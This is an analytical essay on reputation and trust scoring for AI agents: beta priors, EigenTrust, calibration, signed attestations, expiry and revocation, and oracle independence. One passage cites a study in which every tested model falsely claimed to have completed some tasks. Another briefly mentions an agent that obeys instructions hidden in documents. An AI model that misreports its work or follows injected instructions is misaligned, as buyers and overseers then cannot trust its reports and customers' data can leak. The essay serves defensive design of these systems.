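An oracle has to be careful about whether it discounts ratings before or after combining them. Suppose a reviewer with five good marks leaves 200 five-star ratings for the same agent. If the oracle discounts each rating separately and adds up the results, they count for 125 successes. If it first pools the ratings into one opinion and then discounts that, they count for fewer than 5. Pooling first is right when one party is behind all 200 ratings, but the oracle has to know that, and Sybil identities are designed to hide it.

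This refinement has two drawbacks. It ignores honest new reviewers, which hurts most in a young market where everyone is new. The formula also requires a record of how reliable the reviewer's *reviews* are, but the available record may cover something else. In the 2002 design, trading partners rate each other, and a partner's trading record determines the weight of its feedback. A translation agent could do excellent work and still lie about its competitors. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which an agent evaluates others first-hand and separately assesses the credibility of witnesses before accepting their testimony. This requires some way to check the testimony, such as comparing a customer's ratings with the oracle's own tests.

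### A prior for agents with no record

The uniform prior assumes complete ignorance, but an oracle usually knows something about a new agent. It may know which model the agent runs on, or how the operator's other agents have behaved. The beta model can include this by replacing the two imaginary jobs with *W* imaginary jobs, of which a fraction *b* succeed:

mean = (*r* + *Wb*) / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

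The uniform prior is the case *b* = 0.5 and *W* = 2. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a labour market for AI agents, computes a base rate like *b* from recent scores across the whole market on the same task. An oracle could instead estimate *b* from agents built on the same model or run by the same operator.

For the buyer who breaks even at 0.80, this choice decides whether a newcomer gets work:

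| Prior | *b* | *W* | Newcomer's estimate | Successes in a row needed to reach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Borrowed from good agents on the same model | 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Wary, for a market full of throwaway names | 0.3 | 10 | 0.30 | 25 |

Under the borrowed prior, buyers who go by the mean hire the new agent at once. Under the other two they never do, so the agent can't get the successes it needs at full price. It could cut its price, since a buyer who values the translation at $25 breaks even at $12.50 if the estimate is 0.50, and at $7.50 if it is 0.30. These discounts are a form of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. The oracle could also send the agent test jobs. Similarly, agents in the simulated labour market that fail to win a job can train instead and have their benchmark score added to their public reputation.

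A high prior helps honest newcomers, but it also lets cheats return to 0.90 by registering a new name. The oracle also can't tell from an agent's model whether the operator delivers what customers paid for. A prior based on the operator's history addresses both problems, as long as the operator can't easily escape that history by starting a new company.

A borrowed prior can also look like evidence. The 0.90 in the table is based on no jobs by the agent itself, but it looks the same as a 0.90 earned over 1,000 jobs. The oracle should therefore report how much of a score comes from the prior. With a smaller *W*, an agent's own record outweighs the prior sooner. If *W* is 10 and an agent starting at 0.90 succeeds only 60% of the time, its estimate would typically still be 0.75 after ten jobs and 0.65 after fifty.

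Internet-Drafts have begun to specify starting scores for new agents. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), known as AGTP-TRUST, recommends that new agents start between 0.40 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. A buyer with a threshold of 0.80 would reject all new agents that start in this range.

### EigenTrust

Weighting reviewers by reputation is circular, because each reviewer's reputation depends on other reviewers. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) solves for everyone's reputation at once. The paper deals with file sharing, where people download files from strangers, some of whom supply fakes, but the method works for any group whose members rate each other.

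Take three agents, A, B and C, that hire one another for small jobs.

1. Each agent subtracts its bad experiences with another agent from its good ones. A gets +8 for B and +2 for C. B gets +6 for A, but −3 for C, which did one job well and four badly. C gets +5 for each of the others.
2. Each agent sets negative results to zero and divides the rest by their total. A now gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C. B gives all of its trust to A, and C gives half to each. Dividing by the total prevents a dishonest agent from awarding a friend a million points.
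3. Everyone starts with an equal share of reputation, 1/3, and passes it on in these proportions. A receives all of B's share and half of C's, which makes 0.50. B receives 0.43 and C receives 0.07.
4. The agents repeat step 3 until the shares stop changing. They settle at 0.476 for A, 0.429 for B and 0.095 for C.

The result is the principal eigenvector of the matrix of trust proportions, hence the name EigenTrust. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, Kamvar and colleagues found that the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

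Now suppose that B and C belong to one dishonest operator. They give all their trust to each other, and both have cheated A. A has no one to trust, so the system needs a rule for where its share goes. If A spreads its share evenly over all three agents, it keeps a third each round and receives nothing from the others. Its reputation falls from 1/3 to 1/9 to 1/27 and so on towards zero, while B and C approach 0.5 each.

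Pre-trusted members fix this. These are members that the designers have reason to believe are honest, such as the founders of the network. In every round, a fixed fraction *a* of all reputation goes back to them:

new shares = (1 − *a*) × (shares passed on) + *a* × (equal shares for pre-trusted members, zero for everyone else)

A member that trusts nobody also gives its share to the pre-trusted members. If A trusts nobody and is the only pre-trusted member, it keeps its whole share. With *a* at 0.2, B and C lose a fifth of their combined reputation to A in every round and get nothing back, so their reputation falls toward zero and A's rises toward 1. Pre-trusted members also guarantee that the shares settle. Without them, two agents that pass all their reputation back and forth can make the shares swing forever.

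This protection depends on the judgement of the pre-trusted members. If B does one small job for A honestly, and A has no other good experiences, the normalisation in step 2 directs all of A's trust to B. The shares then settle at 0.20 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.36 for C. The effect would be smaller in a larger network, because A would have other agents to trust, but the weakness would remain. Kamvar and colleagues warn that no pre-trusted member must belong to a dishonest group, but leave open how to choose these members. In a market for agents, whoever chooses them has a lot of power over the scores.

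In simulations of the method with up to 70% dishonest members acting individually, fake files made up about 10% of downloads, and most of those came from honest members' mistakes. This is encouraging, but the simulated file-sharers followed fixed strategies, and the test assumed that the dishonest ones didn't interfere with the calculation itself.

EigenTrust scores are also relative. They always add up to 1, so A's 0.476 shows that it has more reputation than B, but not how often its work is good. A group of three excellent agents could get the same scores as a group of three mediocre ones. The method also can't distinguish a bad record from no record, because B's trust in C would be zero even if they had never met.

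Newcomers therefore start at zero. To give them a chance, Kamvar and colleagues choose a member with zero reputation 10% of the time, and otherwise choose among the rest with probability proportional to reputation. When everyone in their simulation instead picked the member with the highest score, one member was on course to supply nearly all the files it could, and it was a different member in each run. If buyers of agents' services all hire the top-ranked agent, one agent could come to dominate by chance in the same way.

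A more basic obstacle to using EigenTrust for agents is that it follows chains of trust, which require raters to be rated themselves. If human customers rate translation agents and nobody rates the customers, there is no chain to follow. *MiniRep* had to adapt the method for its comparison because the agents in its setting don't rate one another. The beta model avoids this problem because it needs only the ratings themselves.

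### One number or many

All these methods can produce either one score for an agent or a separate score for each task and property. Averaging everything into one score lets strengths make up for weaknesses, even those that should rule an agent out. Suppose the translation agent scores 95 out of 100 on nine properties but 10 on security, because it follows instructions hidden in customers' documents. Its plain average is 86.5, and a law firm that chose it on that basis might have its clients' contracts leaked.

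*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework that scores agents with ten modules, computes a weighted average but caps the overall score at 30 if security or either of two other critical components scores 29.9 or less. The agent above would get 30 instead of 86.5. The cap also means that a tiny change in one component can greatly change the overall score. If the agent's security score rose from 29.9 to 30.0, its overall score, with equal weights, would jump from 30 to 88.5. A buyer who saw only the 88.5 would not know how close the agent was to being capped.

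Mixing tasks causes a similar problem. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposal for a decentralised reputation system, gives a hypothetical case in which two agents bid for a security audit. One has done 500 debugging tasks with 92% success. The other has done 50 debugging tasks with 88% success and 30 security audits with 85% success, and experts checked the audits by hand. A single score would probably rank the first agent higher because its record is longer and better. If the beta model is applied to each type of task separately, the second agent has a mean of 0.83 for security audits and the first has 0.50, because it has never done one.

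*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes replacing a single trust score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each tied to a context such as translating legal documents.

There is still a good case for a single score. A purchasing agent choosing among forty translators can simply sort them by it. If each translator has ten scores, one will rarely be better than another on all ten, so someone has to decide how to weigh accuracy against speed. Many buyers would do that worse than a competent oracle. *AgentAudit* combines its ten scores into one, citing the difficulty of comparing them across many agents.

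A more detailed profile also has less evidence for each entry. If an agent has done 1,000 jobs and the oracle divides them among 100 combinations of task and property, each entry rests on about ten jobs. A record of 900 successes in 1,000 becomes a hundred records of roughly 9 in 10, each with a lower bound near 0.64. The oracle can partly compensate by using the agent's overall record as the prior for entries with little evidence, with a small *W* so that the specific evidence soon outweighs the prior. But this reintroduces some of the averaging, and it would make the agent's Japanese translations look better than they are if the good record comes entirely from Spanish.

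A sensible compromise is to use the profile to rule agents out and a number to rank the rest. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture for systems of agents that follows this order. The system first rejects every provider that violates a hard constraint, such as a limit on where data may be stored or a minimum level of trust, and may then rank the others by reliability, cost, speed and similar factors. The ranking number can differ between buyers because each buyer's task determines which profile entries go into it.

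### The five dimensions of the Trust Index

GoDaddy's Trust Index specification, with its five scores from 0 to 100, takes a middle course between one number and a full profile.

| Dimension | What it concerns | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Whether the agent's live records match the registered ones | The public registration log and the agent's signed description |
| Identity | Who stands behind the agent | Certificates naming an organisation, company identifiers |
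| Solvency | Whether the party behind the agent can pay what it owes | Statements from outside parties |
| Behaviour | How the agent has acted | Transactions, completed payments, disputes, some outside statements |
| Safety | Whether the agent is likely to do harm | Statements from outside parties |

According to *TRUST INDEX SPEC*, real-time signals about behaviour also update the other four scores. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* lists examples of these signals, including the share of transactions that succeed, response times and reports of malware. If attackers exploited a new flaw and an agent's success rate collapsed, its score would fall before anyone revoked its certificate.

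The operator can raise two of the scores just by supplying more documentation. In Courtney and colleagues' list of optional items, a certificate that names the organisation raises the identity score, and a hosted description of the agent raises the integrity score. These are reasonable rewards for openness, but they have nothing to do with the quality of the agent's work.

Separate scores keep an average from hiding a very low score in one dimension. An agent with 95 for integrity and identity, 90 for behaviour and safety, and 10 for solvency has an average of 76. A company about to pay the agent $50,000 in advance should care mainly about the 10, because it may never get a refund. However, none of the five dimensions is tied to a task, so the translation agent's work on Spanish contracts and Japanese patents would presumably count towards the same behaviour score.

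The specification also lets each provider use any algorithm and any weights, so two conforming oracles can disagree widely about the same data. If the agent with 900 successes in 1,000 jobs failed its next 25, an oracle that never discounts old evidence would compute a success rate of 0.88 and could publish a behaviour score of 88. An oracle with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would compute 0.14 and could publish 14. A buyer who compares one agent's score of 88 with another's 80 therefore has to check that both come from the same oracle.

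Hood defends this freedom by comparing providers to credit bureaus, which score the same person differently and keep their formulas secret. His draft treats the formula as the provider's intellectual property but recommends that providers publish a description of their method. Competition could lead to better methods, and dishonest operators would find a single mandatory formula easier to study. But lenders can check a credit score against years of repayments, and the buyers of agents' services have no comparable record yet.

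Hood advises against combining scores with a simple average, because a low score for the agent's origin should outweigh high scores elsewhere. He also warns that a score based mainly on compliance with the provider's own policies shows only whether that provider trusts the agent.

An agent's score can change substantially depending on how the oracle handles missing evidence. His draft gives an example of a published score with an overall value of 0.78, component scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85, and no value for the fifth component, reputation among other agents. The average is 0.83 if the oracle ignores the missing value, 0.76 if it fills in a neutral 0.50, and 0.66 if it uses zero. The draft also allows providers to combine the components in other ways, so the reader can't tell how the 0.78 was calculated.

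### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. If an oracle gives a group of agents 0.9, meaning a 90% chance of success, about 90% of their tasks should succeed. The beta model's mean is a probability of this kind, so anyone with the right data can check it. An EigenTrust share is not, because it is relative to other agents' shares. A score under Hood's draft is not one either, because the draft defines 0 as no trust, 0.5 as neutral and 1 as maximum trust but leaves the values in between to each provider's policy. An oracle would have to state what its 0.9 predicts before anyone could check whether the score is calibrated.

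To test calibration, an evaluator collects pairs of scores and outcomes. Each score *c* must date from before the job, and each outcome *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The evaluator sorts the pairs into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of successes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of metrics for agents, gives the standard summary of the gaps:

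calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share of successes in the bin − average score in the bin|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of pairs in a bin and *N* is the total number of pairs. The metric in that collection is 1 minus this error, so a higher value is better.

A good oracle must discriminate as well as be calibrated, meaning that it gives higher scores before successes than before failures. If 70% of all jobs succeed, an oracle that gives every agent 0.70 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. The Brier score measures both properties. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the oracle's score and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower is better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares two code-reviewing agents, one that always reports 70% confidence and one that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If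 each is right 70% of the time, the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second has 0.03.

The data needed for an oracle are harder to get than the formulas suggest:

- There must be enough of them. With 100 independent jobs in the 0.9 bin, the observed share of successes has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Reducing that to two points takes about 860 jobs, and they should come from many agents so that one busy agent doesn't determine the result.
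- They must include agents with low scores. Buyers avoid these agents, so ordinary transactions reveal little about whether a score of 0.3 was deserved. The oracle would have to send them test jobs.
- Somebody other than the oracle should judge the outcomes, or the oracle will be grading its own predictions.

Even the outcomes can be unreliable. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five agent set-ups on 108 benchmark tasks. When they ran each task five times, the scores for 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the agent, fell into more than one band. Every model also falsely claimed to have completed some tasks. A test of calibration therefore needs repeated runs and can't rely on an agent's own report of success.

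Using a language model as the judge introduces another source of error. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), such a judge agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. If its mistakes were equally likely on good and bad work, agents that succeed 90% of the time would appear to succeed only 82% to 86% of the time. An oracle that correctly predicted 90% would then look overconfident. An evaluator could correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

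A limited search of the research literature found no published trust score for agents that had been tested in this way, though such a test may exist. The calibration studies it did find, including *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, test how well confidence estimates match an agent's own results. An outside oracle's score is a different prediction made from different evidence, so good results in those studies don't show that an oracle's scores are calibrated. Until an oracle publishes its past scores alongside independently judged outcomes, buyers can cautiously use its scores to rank agents, but they have no good reason to treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of success.

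## What a live attestation says and when it expires

A buyer receives a score as part of an attestation, and the other fields determine what the buyer can conclude from the score. Suppose the oracle finishes its 50 test jobs with the translation agent on 6 November and signs an attestation about them on 9 November. A complete attestation would have nine fields.

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
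|---|---|---|
| Subject and version | The agent at translate.example, version 1.5.0 | The operator switches to a cheaper model and keeps showing the old result |
| Property | Accuracy, in a bilingual reviewer's judgement | A law firm takes the statement as evidence that the agent keeps documents confidential |
| Task scope | Spanish-to-English contracts | A buyer relies on the statement for Japanese patents |
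| Value | 46 of 50 accepted | A buyer takes "tested" to mean "passed" |
| Uncertainty | 95% probability that the true rate is above 0.83 | 9 successes in 10 look as good as 900 in 1,000 |
| Time of measurement | 2 to 6 November | The oracle signs last year's results again and they look new |
| Expiry | 16 November | The operator goes on showing the statement after the agent has got worse |
| Issuer | The oracle's name and public key | The operator vouches for its own agent and buyers think an outsider did |
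| Signature | Covers all the fields above | Anyone can change 46 to 50 |

Statements in actual use can contain much less. The ERC-8004 explorer run by QuickNode, a blockchain services company, lists entries from 11 February 2026 in which one issuer gave five agents the same rating, "trust 85.0", with the tag "oracle-screening". Each entry shows the agent's number, the issuer's address and the date, but no task, uncertainty or expiry. The same address gave other agents 30.0 later that month, so the screening separates some agents from others. But a buyer can't tell from the list whether 85 refers to honesty, reliability or the quality of the work. Some of the issuer's other entries read "liveness 100.0", which is more useful because it at least specifies a property.

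### Checking the signature

A signature protects only buyers who check it properly. According to Glama's *trustlayer*, a directory page for FeedOracle's trust tools for AI agents, FeedOracle withdrew its verify_signature tool on 9 August 2026. The withdrawal notice states that the tool "performs no cryptographic signature verification" and that comparing hashes is different from verifying a signature.

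A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that anyone can compute. If a cheat changes 46 to 50 and computes a new hash, the altered statement matches the new hash. A real signature check would fail, because the cheat would need the oracle's private key to sign the altered text.

FeedOracle withdrew two related tools on the same day, one for fetching signed facts and one for recording evidence on a blockchain. It deserves credit for the blunt notices. But Glama still lists the server as healthy, with 100% uptime over the previous day, and FeedOracle still offers the tool that gives agents a reputation score from 0 to 100. A buyer that only checked whether the service was running would have noticed nothing wrong. PolicyLayer's catalogue entry for another oracle's tool, *verify_signature*, similarly describes a function that returns true or false, then adds "Backend pending (Q3 2026)".

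Buyers should therefore check signatures on their own machines, using an established cryptographic library and a public key obtained separately from the statement. They should also test the check by changing one digit in a genuine statement, recomputing any hash, and confirming that the check fails.

### Fresh signatures on old evidence

Signing an attestation costs an oracle almost nothing, but gathering the evidence for it is expensive. At $20 a job, 50 test jobs cost $1,000, not counting the reviewer's pay. Repeating them weekly would cost $52,000 a year for a single agent, and repeating them every five minutes would cost $288,000 a day. An operator who wants the oracle to look up to date will therefore be tempted to re-sign old results every five minutes without running new tests.

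Buyers should judge the age of the evidence by when it was measured. On 16 November, the example statement is seven days old but its oldest test is fourteen days old. If a recent code attestation shows that version 1.5.0 is still running, the oracle can give the date of that check next to the test dates.

Leaving dates out of signed messages is also a practical security problem outside the agent field. Parcl Labs' *date field in signed price message & pre-signing validation* (2026) describes a price oracle that added a date to its signed message as a security fix. The oracle also no longer signs any price with an expiry more than 25 hours ahead.

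### AGTP-TRUST

Chris Hood of the company Nomotic wrote AGTP-TRUST as part of the Agent Transfer Protocol, his proposed set of rules for communication between agents. He published the first version on 12 May 2026 and the fourth on 30 October. AGTP-TRUST is an active individual Internet-Draft that expires on 3 May 2027. Hood calls it an early working draft, and its list of dimensions and method of computation are still placeholders.

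Under the draft, an agent's identity document can include a trust score from 0 to 1, along with the time the issuer computed it, which is required for any score. The issuer can add separate scores for five dimensions: the agent's origin, its code attestation, its past behaviour, its reputation among other agents and its compliance with policy. The issuer's signature covers all of this, so nobody can attach a new time to an old score. A relying party must verify the signature and check that the score is between 0 and 1, is recent enough, and comes from an issuer whose scores it accepts. If any check fails, the relying party must not use the score in decisions about the agent's authority.

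Under the June version, relying parties were to reject a score that had no time of computation. Since October, Hood has had them treat the agent as having no score but still accept the rest of the document as proof of identity. The change is sensible because a missing date doesn't make the agent's identity less certain.

The draft has no expiry field. Instead, the relying party sets a maximum age based on what it is about to do, and Hood recommends these limits:

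| Action | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Reading information | 24 hours |
| Running a task with no outside effects | 1 hour |
| Running a task that changes outside data | 5 minutes |
| Delegating elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Making a purchase | 30 seconds |

The 30-second limit for purchases is hard to reconcile with another recommendation, that issuers refresh the scores of agents that handle transactions at least every five minutes. If an issuer refreshes a score exactly every five minutes, the score is less than 30 seconds old only a tenth of the time, so a purchasing agent that checks it at a random moment would reject it nine times out of ten. Hood also asks issuers to keep most scores within the recommended limits, which for purchases would require a new score about every 30 seconds.

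A more serious weakness is that Hood measures freshness from when a score is computed. An issuer could recompute a score every 30 seconds from last year's tests and satisfy every limit in the table. The score also has no fields for the time of measurement, the task or the margin of uncertainty. An issuer may define extra dimensions, such as one for Spanish contracts, but doesn't have to.

### NBTP

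*NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)* (Pelto, 2026) proposes a system in which trust decays unless new evidence arrives. Edward Pelto of NirvanAI submitted this individual Internet-Draft on 4 April 2026. It expired on 6 October, and no newer version has turned up. NirvanAI filed a patent disclosure for the draft on the day he submitted it (IETF, 2026), so anyone who wants to build on the design should check the licensing terms.

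In NBTP, an agent sends samples of its text to independent oracles. Each oracle rates the samples from 0 to 1 on three kinds of deviation (drift in coherence, density of hallucinations and "alignment friction") and signs the ratings. The draft lets each oracle choose how to measure these but requires it to publish its method. The agent then broadcasts the signed ratings, and each relying party checks them with public keys it already has and computes its own trust score. This check requires no contact with a central server, and no central authority learns who is checking whom. The drawback is that relying parties who have received different ratings can compute different scores for the same agent.

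Between ratings, the score decays exponentially:

*T*(*t*) = *T*(*t*₀) × e^(−λ(*t* − *t*₀))

Here *T*(*t*₀) is the score at the last update and λ is the decay rate, 0.001 per second by default. The rate rises when the network is busy or many agents are behaving oddly. Even on a quiet network, a score of 0.90 falls below 0.70 in about four minutes, and relying parties then treat the agent as suspect. After about thirteen and a half minutes, the score falls below 0.40 and the agent goes into quarantine and must qualify again as a newcomer.

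The default settings look too harsh. A clean rating adds at most 0.05 to the score, but an agent rated every five minutes loses 26% of its score between ratings. Even if every rating is clean, its score falls towards 0.05/0.26, or about 0.19, and the agent ends up in quarantine. It would need a clean rating about once a minute to stay above 0.70. Pelto lets networks choose a decay rate ten times lower, which would solve this problem but make scores slower to reflect missing evidence.

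Silence counts against the agent in several ways:

- An agent must broadcast a sign of life at least every two minutes. After five minutes without one, relying parties treat it as suspect, though the next signal can restore its status at once.
- An agent may miss two rating periods without penalty. After that, relying parties halve its score and double its decay rate.
- If an agent falls silent in two or more settings, such as chat and payments, within the same five minutes, relying parties multiply its score by 0.6.

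These rules make sense because an agent delivers its own ratings and could otherwise hide a bad one by saying nothing. But they don't stop an agent from collecting ratings from several oracles and broadcasting only the best. An agent can also be silent for innocent reasons. A translation agent, for example, might have no customers that afternoon. The draft lets agents announce maintenance, but this suspends only the penalty for missing signs of life, for at most an hour.

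The ratings measure how far an agent departs from its own usual pattern, not how good it is. A consistently mediocre translator could score well, while one that improved sharply after an upgrade might look suspicious. Pelto acknowledges part of this problem. A deployment without a tested baseline for normal behaviour must present its scores as risk indicators and must not use them as the only reason to revoke an agent or refuse it service.

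NBTP also shows why a signature has to cover every field. As written, the oracle's signature leaves out the identifier of the network where the agent earned the rating. The agent signs the whole message, but it could change the identifier before signing. If an oracle used the same key on a test network and a live one, an agent could earn ratings on the test network and present them on the live one.

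### What a delay costs

Suppose the translation agent starts returning useless text while buyers pay it a combined $20 a minute. The oracle takes 10 minutes to detect the fault and 1 minute to publish a lower score. Buyers reuse a cached (stored) copy of the old score for up to 60 minutes. They can therefore rely on the old score for 10 + 1 + 60 = 71 minutes and pay $1,420 for useless text.

This is the worst case, in which every buyer stored the old score just before the new one appeared. If their copies instead expire at evenly spread times, the average buyer uses the old score for 30 minutes after the oracle publishes the new one. The total is then equivalent to 41 minutes of payments, or $820.

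| How long buyers keep a score | Longest misplaced reliance | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, as in the example statement | 7 days and 11 minutes | $201,820 |
| 60 minutes | 71 minutes | $1,420 |
| 5 minutes | 16 minutes | $320 |
| 30 seconds | 11.5 minutes | $230 |
| No caching | 11 minutes | $220 |

Reducing the cache time from 60 minutes to 5 saves up to $1,100, but reducing it further to 30 seconds saves only another $90. By then, most of the loss comes from the time it takes to detect the fault, so money is better spent on faster detection. Subtle faults take longer to detect. If the agent began mistranslating one clause in twenty, detection might take days of testing, which a 30-second expiry would not shorten.

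An attestation can also be cached twice, first by the oracle and then by the buyer. SENTINEL, a service that scores buyers and sellers in agent payments, gives out cached attestations for free. If an oracle hands out copies that are up to an hour old and a buyer keeps one for another hour, the buyer may rely on a score that is two hours old. Buyers can avoid this by measuring an attestation's age from the date in it instead of from when they downloaded it.

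### Short expiry and revocation lists

An oracle can limit misplaced reliance on its statements by making them expire quickly or by issuing longer-lived ones that it can cancel. It cancels a statement by adding the statement's number to a revocation list, which relying parties must check before they act.

*KTP-Oracle* (Perkins, 2025), a draft specification from outside the IETF, uses both short expiry times and revocation. Its oracle controls what agents may do within a zone and issues signed proofs that expire after 10 seconds by default. An agent should fetch a new proof every 5 seconds, or 17,280 times a day. The oracle can also revoke a proof early by listing it as revoked and notifying the agent and the other oracle servers. The steps for checking a proof cover its expiry, its signature, the agent's identity and the limits on the agent's actions, but omit the revocation list, so a relying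 party that followed them would accept a revoked proof until it expired. The risk is small with a 10-second expiry, but would be serious if someone copied the design with a seven-day expiry.

Revocation lists require far fewer signatures than short expiry times. An oracle with 10,000 agents and a five-minute expiry must sign 2.88 million statements a day. It could instead sign one list every five minutes, or 288 a day, and leave the statements valid for a week. If buyers always fetched the latest list, the longest a buyer in the example could wrongly rely on a statement would again be 16 minutes.

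Buyers have to obtain a revocation list, and an attacker who can block it or supply an old copy can make a revoked statement look valid. The list therefore needs its own signature, date and expiry, and a buyer that can't get a current list should treat the statement as unconfirmed. Short-lived statements avoid this problem because the buyer has nothing else to look up.

A long expiry with a revocation list suits facts that change through identifiable events, such as an operator replacing the certified version. Test results can go out of date without any such event, and nobody will revoke a statement because of a fault that nobody has noticed. Statements about quality should therefore expire fairly soon, even if the oracle also keeps a revocation list.

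When an operator releases a new version of an agent on the Agent Name Service, GoDaddy leaves the old version's certificate valid for 24 to 72 hours so that customers can switch. In an emergency, the agent's owner can skip this period and revoke the certificate immediately. If the operator instead fixes a dangerous fault through an ordinary release, the faulty version keeps a valid certificate for up to three days.

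Oracles also need a way to revoke their own keys. Someone who steals an oracle's signing key can sign new statements with the current date, so relying parties can't detect these forgeries by limiting the age of the statements they accept. In AGTP-TRUST, Hood recommends that relying parties using one method of looking up issuers' keys store those keys for an hour by default, so some might keep accepting a stolen key for up to an hour after the issuer revokes it.

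### When the oracle cannot be reached

If a buyer can't reach the oracle, it can keep using a statement it already has until that statement expires. After that, it should treat the agent as having no attestation, not a bad one. Hood applies the same principle to issuers' keys. If a network failure stops a relying party from fetching a key, it treats the agent's identity as less well established, but not as false.

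A buyer should not extend the expiry just because the oracle is down. Otherwise an operator whose agent had just failed could flood the oracle with traffic to keep the agent's good score valid. But if buyers refuse all business during an outage, a competitor could shut down a whole market by attacking its oracle. In the system that Perkins describes, "Downtime means agents cannot act." Its target of 99.99% availability still allows 53 minutes of downtime a year, and with 10-second proofs almost any interruption would stop every agent in the zone.

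Under Pelto's compromise, relying parties halve the decay rate and stop counting missed ratings when no oracle is reachable. A score of 0.90 then stays above 0.70 for about eight minutes instead of four. It would still fall to about 0.15 in an hour, so a long outage would put every agent into quarantine. The rule also doesn't help if an attacker floods a single agent's connection, because the oracles remain reachable and the agent still gets the penalties for silence.

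On the $20 translation, the buyer gains $3 on average if the agent is as good as before and loses $20 if the agent has broken down completely. Going ahead is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown since the last good statement is below 3/23, or about 13%. The chance may well be that low a few minutes after the expiry, but an unexplained outage is itself a reason for caution. The buyer could also consult another oracle, offer payment on delivery or wait. It should wait if the payment is larger than it can afford to lose.

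### Speed and false alarms

An oracle that reacts quickly will sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose it receives the outcome of each of the translation agent's jobs, one a minute, and the agent normally fails 8% of them. If the oracle lowers the score after a single failure, it will detect a complete breakdown within a minute, but it will also raise a false alarm every 12.5 minutes on average. If it waits for three failures in a row, it will take three minutes to detect a breakdown, which costs buyers another $40, but false alarms will come only about once every 35 hours. Waiting for three failures adds a longer delay when the fault is partial. If the agent starts failing half its jobs, the oracle will take 14 minutes on average to detect the change, instead of the 2 minutes it would take with the single-failure rule.

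These figures depend on honest reports. If customers report the outcomes, a competitor can order three translations in a row for $60 and report them all as useless. If the oracle then suspends the agent for an hour, the agent loses $1,200 in sales. The attack is free if the oracle accepts complaints without proof of purchase.

Reputation scores in GoDaddy's design "drop instantly" when an agent's success rate collapses. They also draw on community reports, so a competitor could quickly lower an agent's score by filing a false report.

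An oracle can reduce this problem by reacting at different speeds to different kinds of evidence. It can act immediately on facts it can verify itself, such as a stolen key or a change in the program's fingerprint. After a complaint, it should instead send the agent test jobs and mark the agent as under review, with a reason and a short expiry. Buyers could switch to payment on delivery in the meantime.

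Suspending the agent while the tests run would be harder to judge. If the tests take ten minutes, a suspension saves buyers up to $200 when the complaint is true and costs an honest operator $200 in sales when it is false. That might be acceptable once, but a competitor could file a new complaint every ten minutes and keep the agent suspended all day. To prevent this, the oracle should require proof of purchase and give less weight to complaints from customers whose earlier complaints were contradicted by its tests.

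## Who does the measuring and how others can check it

An attestation is worth something to a buyer only if the oracle measured the agent honestly and competently. The difficulty comes out in three steps:

1. The purchasing agent can't see how well the translation agent works before paying. It relies on the oracle's statement that a reviewer accepted 46 of 50 contracts.
2. A valid signature shows who made this statement, not that it is true. The oracle could have skipped the tests, marked them carelessly, or taken money to write 46 instead of 30.
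3. The buyer therefore depends on the oracle instead of the agent. If a second oracle vouches for the first, the buyer depends on the second.

Blockchain programmers call this the oracle problem. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) applies it to agents and concludes that such evidence is "only as trustworthy as the party that measures whether the conditions are met". *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a related danger called evidence laundering. An attacker who takes over a system that signs records can sign an invented event or leave out an unfavorable one, and the false record will pass every format and signature check.

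Depending on an oracle can still be an improvement, because thousands of buyers can share the cost of examining one oracle, while hardly anyone would investigate a $20 translator. But buyers also have to account for their doubts about the oracle. Suppose the chance of good work is 90% if the oracle is honest and 50% if its statement is worthless. If the oracle is honest with probability *h*, the overall chance of good work is 0.9*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*), which reaches the buyer's break-even point of 0.80 at *h* = 0.75. A buyer who is less than 75% sure that the oracle is honest should not pay, even though the signature is valid.

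### Several measurers

A buyer could consult several oracles and go with the majority. Suppose there are three, and each passes a bad agent 10% of the time. If they err independently, the majority passes a bad agent only 2.8% of the time. If all three use the same language model to mark the translations, they may make exactly the same mistakes, in which case the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single oracle. If half of each oracle's mistakes come from a weakness they all share, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding more oracles with the same weakness cannot bring that below 5%.

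Oracles can share weaknesses. For example, they may draw on the same public ratings, send test jobs that operators learn to recognise, or depend on the same customers for income. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is moving its RiskRubric scoring scheme from one central evaluator to several organisations that use a shared method. Having several evaluators makes it more likely that someone will notice a new kind of failure, and the shared method keeps their scores comparable. But the shared method also passes any blind spot on to all of them. If its rules leave out long contracts, every organisation will miss them and still get reassuringly stable results when it repeats the test.

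The key question is who controls the original records, the rules and the signing keys. Li and Xia point out that several issuers who collude can produce a consistent set of false records. Collusion is harder to arrange between parties with opposed interests. In one of Li and Xia's scenarios, a customer's system records that it blocked an action, while the supplier's system records that the action took effect. Neither record settles what happened, but the conflict shows that something needs investigating. Such a conflict might never appear between two oracles that work for the same operator.

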